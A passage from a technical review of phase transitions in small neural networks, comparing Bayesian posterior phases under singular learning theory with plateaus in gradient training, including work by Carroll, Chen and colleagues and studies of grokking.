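where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, and ϑ runs from 1 to 3. The inputs, the prior and the sampling procedure are the same as before.

At ϑ = 1 the three vectors add up to zero, which is the condition for orientation reversal. A student with all three units reversed, their biases changed from −⅓ to ⅓ and the output constant set to −1 still computes the teacher's function. The activation boundaries enclose a triangle in the middle of the square. All three units are inactive there in the original arrangement and active in the reversed one, where their slopes cancel.

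The reversed arrangement had a smaller share of the posterior than the original, even at ϑ = 1, where both fit perfectly, and it never became the leading phase.

This is a useful control because the arrangements have the same loss, the same number of working units and the same learning coefficient. The student has 13 weights. Three of its directions are rescalings and the remaining ten all change the function, so λ = 5 in both cases. Any difference in posterior mass must therefore come from the constant term of the free energy or from the sampler. An experimenter who saw only the phase shares might easily have mistaken this preference for evidence of a lower λ.

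Carroll traced the difference to the inner region, using an even simpler example of reversal. Small errors in the weights of inactive units have no effect there. In the reversed arrangement, the units are active and have to cancel, so the same errors tilt the output across the whole region. That arrangement therefore tolerates less error and occupies a smaller volume at any given loss.

A case with one input shows the size of the effect. Let the teacher be ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1), with inputs uniform between −R and R. The second derivatives of the loss give the original arrangement a larger volume than the reversed one by a factor of

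√(1 + 16/(R − 1)³),

leaving the prior aside. This is 4.1 at R = 2, 1.7 at R = 3 and 1.1 at R = 5. As the range of inputs widens, the inner region contains a smaller part of the data and the advantage disappears. Carroll likewise found that widening the input range reduces the relative error from the inner region, and suggested that the two phases may share a learning coefficient and differ only in lower-order geometry. The count of ten directions supports that suggestion.

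The prior also slightly favors the original arrangement. In the three-unit experiment, the reversed arrangement requires an output constant of −1 instead of 0, which lowers its prior density by a factor of 1.6. Neither this factor nor the difference in curvature grows with n, so the ratio of the two arrangements' shares should settle at a fixed value as n increases. A difference in λ would make the ratio change as a power of n.

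### The disappearance of the reversed phase

When ϑ is above 1, the three weight vectors no longer cancel. Reversing all the units then leaves an error of (ϑ − 1) times one of the inputs, which the output constant cannot remove. Adjusting the weights can reduce this error but not eliminate it. In Carroll's samples, the reversed phase vanished at ϑ of about 2. The thesis describes this as a second-order transition that destroys a phase.

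That label uses a broader definition than a jump in the second derivative of the lowest free energy. The reversed phase was never the leading one, so its disappearance hardly affects the student's total free energy. Whether it appears among the posterior draws also depends on how many there are. A phase is expected to contribute fewer than one of 80,000 draws once its free energy exceeds the leading phase's by more than log 80,000, or about 11. With more data, the same error lowers the log-likelihood further, so the phase should vanish at a ϑ closer to 1. The value 2 therefore depends on this experiment's amount of data, noise and number of draws, as well as on the network.

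### A changed teacher and a growing sample

Chen and colleagues distinguish transitions driven by the teacher or the prior from those driven by n, and study only those driven by n. Carroll's experiments rotate the teacher's weights at a fixed n, which changes the loss gap but not log n. The resulting switch shows that some fixed advantage of the one-unit phase can outweigh a small loss gap. It does not show that this advantage grows like log n, because a constant advantage from the prior would also produce a switch.

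The results of both designs can be plotted with θ on one axis and n on the other, where a curve separates the phases. Carroll's switch is one point on that curve. Repeating the rotation at several sample sizes would give more points. By the calculation above, ten times as much data should move the switch from θ = 1.26 to about 1.43, with or without the estimated constants. This shift is several times larger than the shift from changing Δλ between its two values, so the experiment could test how the loss gap depends on the angle. Distinguishing a penalty of (3/2) log n from 2 log n would require a wide range of n and a good calculation of the constants.

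Nobody seems to have published a replication of either experiment, although Carroll has made the sampling code public. Murfet and colleagues also varied the teacher, for networks with ReLU and with SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, but they estimated learning coefficients and did not follow the posterior from one phase to another. The phase diagram for two Gaussian bumps in the previous section is closer to these experiments, since it covers changes in both the teacher and the effective amount of data.

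No one appears to have run a tanh version either. In the closest experiment, Wei and Lau compared the posteriors of a one-unit network under two separate teachers, without moving gradually from one teacher to the other. A two-unit student without biases would be the natural next case, because its exact coefficients are known for one input. Its loss gap scales as the fourth power of the distance between the teacher's incoming weights, whereas the ReLU gap scales as the cube. Tanh also has no dead units, so the student would lack the large set of spare settings that helps the one-unit phase in Carroll's network.

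## Gradient training of the same kinds of network

Gradient descent can also pass through a stage in which two hidden units act as one. The loss hardly changes during this stage and drops once the units separate. Most of the theory concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

### A plateau in the two-unit tanh student

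Two hidden units with identical weights also have identical gradients, so gradient flow never separates them. If their weights are nearly identical, training first fits the best single unit, and the loss then stalls while the small difference between the units grows.

The stall can be long even in the two-unit student without biases. In this example, the teacher is again tanh(0.5x) + tanh(1.5x), the inputs are standard normal, and the loss is half the mean squared error. The student starts near two duplicate units with equal outgoing weights. Close to the best single-unit fit, errors in the shared weights shrink at rates of about 0.9 and 0.03 per unit of time, while the difference between the incoming weights grows at a rate of only about 0.003. That difference takes about 800 units of time to grow tenfold, so a student that starts with a difference of 0.01 needs roughly 1,600 units of time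 to approach the teacher's difference of 1, and one that starts with 0.001 needs roughly 2,400.

Amari and colleagues describe this as a general effect of singularities. Near a degenerate setting, the weights move quickly in some directions and slowly in others, and once training has brought them there, they leave very slowly. This can happen even when the teacher is not degenerate, as in the example above. Gradient flow never leaves duplicates that are local minima, however, which for this teacher are those whose outgoing weights have opposite signs.

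Whether a tanh student gets close to the duplicates depends on its initial weights. When all weights are small, tanh(bx) is close to bx, and every unit grows at the same exponential rate. A unit that starts out twice as large as another is still about twice as large when the curvature of tanh begins to matter, so the two units are not duplicates. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, therefore conclude that tanh networks probably do not, in general, move from one saddle point to another that has one more working unit. The plateau calculated above exists, but training from ordinary small random weights need not reach it.

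### Two ReLU units that merge and split

ReLU units can merge more easily, because two units act as one whenever their incoming weight vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, analyse a teacher network and a student network with two ReLU units each. The inputs are independent and standard normal, there are no biases, and all outgoing weights are fixed at 1. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and form an angle α of at most 90 degrees. Training follows the gradient of the expected loss, as if the data were unlimited.

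From small starting weights, training has three stages:

1. The student's units are too small to affect each other. Each turns towards the direction that correlates best with the teacher's output, which is the bisector of the teacher's two vectors. This happens fast, because a short vector needs little force to turn.
2. Both vectors grow along the bisector until their combined length is that of the best single unit. The student is now close to a saddle point.
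3. The small remaining difference between the vectors grows exponentially, and each vector moves to one of the teacher's.

Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches the teacher's weights from almost every starting point. Their estimate of the time needed to leave the saddle also requires the starting weights to be small and similar in length, with the two vectors on opposite sides of the bisector. Independent normal starting weights meet these conditions with a probability that does not shrink as the number of inputs grows, provided their scale is small enough.

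With three or more inputs, there is another family of saddle points, where the student's vectors lie on either side of the teacher's plane. These vectors point in different directions, so no single unit could compute the student's function. Zhang and colleagues show that every stationary point of a narrow network reappears in wider ones, but leave open whether every plateau in training corresponds to a narrower network. The answer is no, because a plateau near one of these other saddles in Li and colleagues' student would not.

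### Wider students

In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) prove a stepwise result for wider ReLU networks. The n training inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The number of hidden units is at least of order log n and far below an exponential in n. Each unit's outgoing weight starts equal in magnitude to its incoming weight vector, and the proof takes the starting scale to zero.

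In that limit, training jumps between saddle points, and one more unit becomes active at each jump. An inactive unit grows exponentially, at a rate set by the labels it could still help to fit. For example, a unit that responds to 16 of 64 inputs, all with label 1, grows at a rate of √16/64 = 1/16. If it starts at a scale of 0.001, it becomes active after a time of about 16 × log 1,000, or 110. Starting at 0.000001 doubles that time. Town and colleagues compute all the jump times in this way, without training the network. In an experiment with six hidden units and 64 inputs, the loss dropped at the predicted times.

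The spare units in this case are near zero, whereas in the two-unit examples they are duplicates. The smallest network that could fit all the data has two units, one for the positive labels and one for the negative. Training usually activates more, because no unit starts out responding to every input whose label has a given sign. Each new unit fits roughly half of the remaining labels of its sign, so nearly all the labels are fitted after about log n activations.

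*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) finds the same timing without a nonlinearity, with training staying near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of the inverse starting scale, then moving on in a time of order one. Zhang and colleagues find that larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus, and that large ones generally remove them. Extra hidden units barely affect the plateaus in linear networks but shorten them in networks whose units respond quadratically to their incoming weights. In these quadratic networks, the unit that starts out largest grows first, and a wider network has a smaller gap between its largest units. For deeper networks, a proof covering all of training is an open problem, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

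### Training time is not sample size

In these results, the network moves from one effective unit to more while the data stay the same. The critical sample size, by contrast, comes from comparing posteriors for different amounts of data. The two quantities also respond differently to changes in the problem. For Li and colleagues' network, exact formulas for the growth rate of the split and the error of the best single unit give the following values.

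| Angle between teacher vectors | Growth rate of the split | Time to grow tenfold | Mean squared error of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.60 | 3.9 | 0.18 |
| 45° | 0.26 | 8.8 | 0.025 |
| 20° | 0.11 | 21 | 0.0022 |
| 10° | 0.056 | 41 | 0.00028 |

Reducing the angle from 20 to 10 degrees doubles the time the split takes to grow tenfold, so the plateau becomes about twice as long. It also divides the error of a single unit by eight. The critical sample size is roughly inversely proportional to that error, so the data needed to favour two units increase more than eightfold. Doubling the noise variance more than doubles the critical sample size but does not change the gradient of the expected squared error.

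Starting weights, by contrast, affect the escape time but not the posterior, which does not depend on where training starts. If all of them are ten times smaller, the escape takes about 18 more units of time at 20 degrees and 39 more at 10 degrees.

Changing the optimiser can remove the plateau. Amari and colleagues recommend natural gradient descent, which they report avoids this slow stage. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, so it takes larger steps in directions that barely change the output. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares optimisers on two-layer linear networks. Ordinary gradient flow learns the components of the target one at a time and has to escape a saddle point for each, while spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the optimiser Muon, does not pass through these saddles or learn the components in sequence. Both optimisers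 can train the same model on the same data, so the order in which training reaches solutions depends on the optimiser as well as the posterior.

### Polygons during training

Chen and colleagues trained the six-input autoencoder whose posterior they had sampled, using 1,000 data points, batches of 20, and a step size of 0.005. In one set of experiments, training started at a 4-gon with a little added noise and ran for 4,500 epochs, or passes through the data. In another, 400 runs started at samples from the posterior for n = 100.

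The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the losses of known polygons, and the estimated local learning coefficient λ rose at each drop. One common change was from a 4-gon to a 5-gon, which lowers the loss from 0.104 to 0.069 and raises λ by about 2. But most of the 30 random seeds in the first set produced no transition, and Chen and colleagues chose the starting point to make transitions more likely. At the most degenerate polygons, the estimates of λ were negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient, although the estimates were still in the correct order.

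Chen and colleagues give a good reason for training and the posterior to involve the same polygons. Training slows down near critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. The posterior's phases also form around critical points, namely the lowest-loss points of their regions. They add that the transitions need not match. For example, they never saw training change the 5-gon into the 6-gon, even though the 6-gon held most of the posterior at n = 1,000.

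Training can also move towards a phase with less posterior mass. In some runs the 5-gon changed into its variant with a positive sixth bias, which lowers the loss by 0.0069 and raises λ by 1.5. At n = 1,000 the better fit lowers the free energy by 6.9, but the added complexity raises it by 10.4. Apart from constants, the formula therefore gives odds of about 30 to 1 in favour of the original 5-gon, and the variant becomes more probable only when n reaches about 1,600.

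### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that every transition in training has a Bayesian antecedent, meaning that the same two phases swap order by posterior mass at some sample size. That sample size need not be the one used in training, and neither phase has to hold most of the posterior. The change from the 5-gon to its variant therefore satisfies the hypothesis, even though it occurred in training at a sample size where the 5-gon had more posterior mass. The hypothesis does not require every Bayesian transition to appear in training.

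A transition in which the loss, λ and the constant term of the free energy all fall would count against the hypothesis, because the free energy curves of the two phases could then never cross. Since training transitions lower the loss, the hypothesis is mostly a claim that they also raise λ. Chen and colleagues checked the curves for each transition they had seen in training and found a crossing for all but two, both between degenerate 4-gons. Those two were inconclusive because the crossing would come at a small n, where the result depends heavily on the estimated λ and the constants. The researchers did not sample the posterior for each pair of phases, so most of the antecedents are calculated and not observed.

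The hypothesis is hard to apply to the two-unit tanh student because gradient flow escapes the duplicates only where they are saddle points, while a separate one-unit phase can form only where they are local minima. A clear plateau in training and a clear switch in the posterior therefore tend to occur under different conditions for this network. However, noise in the training steps could move the student along the line of duplicates from a minimum to a saddle point.

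### Quadratic units and delayed generalisation

A different kind of transition, called grokking, happens after the training loss is close to zero. The network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies grokking in two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input. The networks are trained on addition modulo a prime p, with each of the two numbers encoded as a vector of length p. The paper states that sample size is not the same as training time, since the data stay fixed while the network generalises.

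They compare a memorising basin with a generalising one, both with near-zero training loss, and derive formulas for λ in each:

- **Generalising.** A hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing ones by c² changes nothing, so 3p − 1 directions matter. If the K units are in general position and the network is not too wide, λ = K(3p − 1)/2.
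- **Memorising.** The incoming weights hardly move from their random starting values, and the outgoing weights do the fitting. If the incoming weights are treated as frozen, λ is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a basin with higher λ to one with lower λ, but the formulas do not support that order. In their main experiment, p is 53 and K is 1,024, which gives a λ of 80,896 for the generalising basin and at most 27,136 for the memorising one. The two values are not directly comparable, because one formula freezes the incoming weights and so omits directions that the other counts.

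The generalising formula also gives too high a value for this task. It implies 161,792 independent ways of changing the function, but there are only 53² possible inputs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 numbers. Cullen and colleagues describe the formula as a reference value and note that λ is lower if several units duplicate one another. With fewer than about 340 distinct units, λ would drop below the upper limit for memorising. They do not report how many units were distinct, and they found that the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to the width.

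The sampled estimates are better evidence for a fall in λ. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimate rose to a peak while accuracy on new data was still poor, then declined as that accuracy improved. Training accuracy barely changed during the decline. The total curvature of the loss followed the estimate at first, but rose again after the network had generalised, while the estimate continued to fall. The estimates use only training data, so they are not just another measure of the error on new data.

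This is the reverse of what Chen and colleagues saw in the autoencoder, where each drop in the loss came with a higher λ, and it could be a counterexample to their hypothesis. If the generalising basin fits at least as well and has a lower λ, the posterior puts more mass on it at every sample size unless the constant term favours memorising. Whether an antecedent exists therefore depends on that constant, which Cullen and colleagues did not calculate.

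### Free energy and waiting times

Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy across a transition predicts how long the transition takes. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which a reaction's waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier. Lakkapragada replaced the barrier with the difference in free energy between the solutions before and after the transition, and expected transitions with larger drops to take longer.

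The first test trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of all pairs as training data, and 168 of them grokked. Among these, waiting time and free energy change were related in the direction Lakkapragada expected, but the fit was poor. Excluding the networks that had not grokked by the end of training also excludes the longest waits, which could distort the relation.

The second test used 60 autoencoders of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied. The fitted line sloped the other way, and its slope reversed again under a simpler method of detecting transitions. Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

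A clear result would have been surprising, because the free energies of two solutions contain no information about the route between them. In the Arrhenius law, the waiting time depends on the barrier, not on the difference between the end states. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating such barriers as future work. At a saddle point there may be no barrier, and the wait then depends on how steeply the loss falls away and how far from the saddle the weights start.
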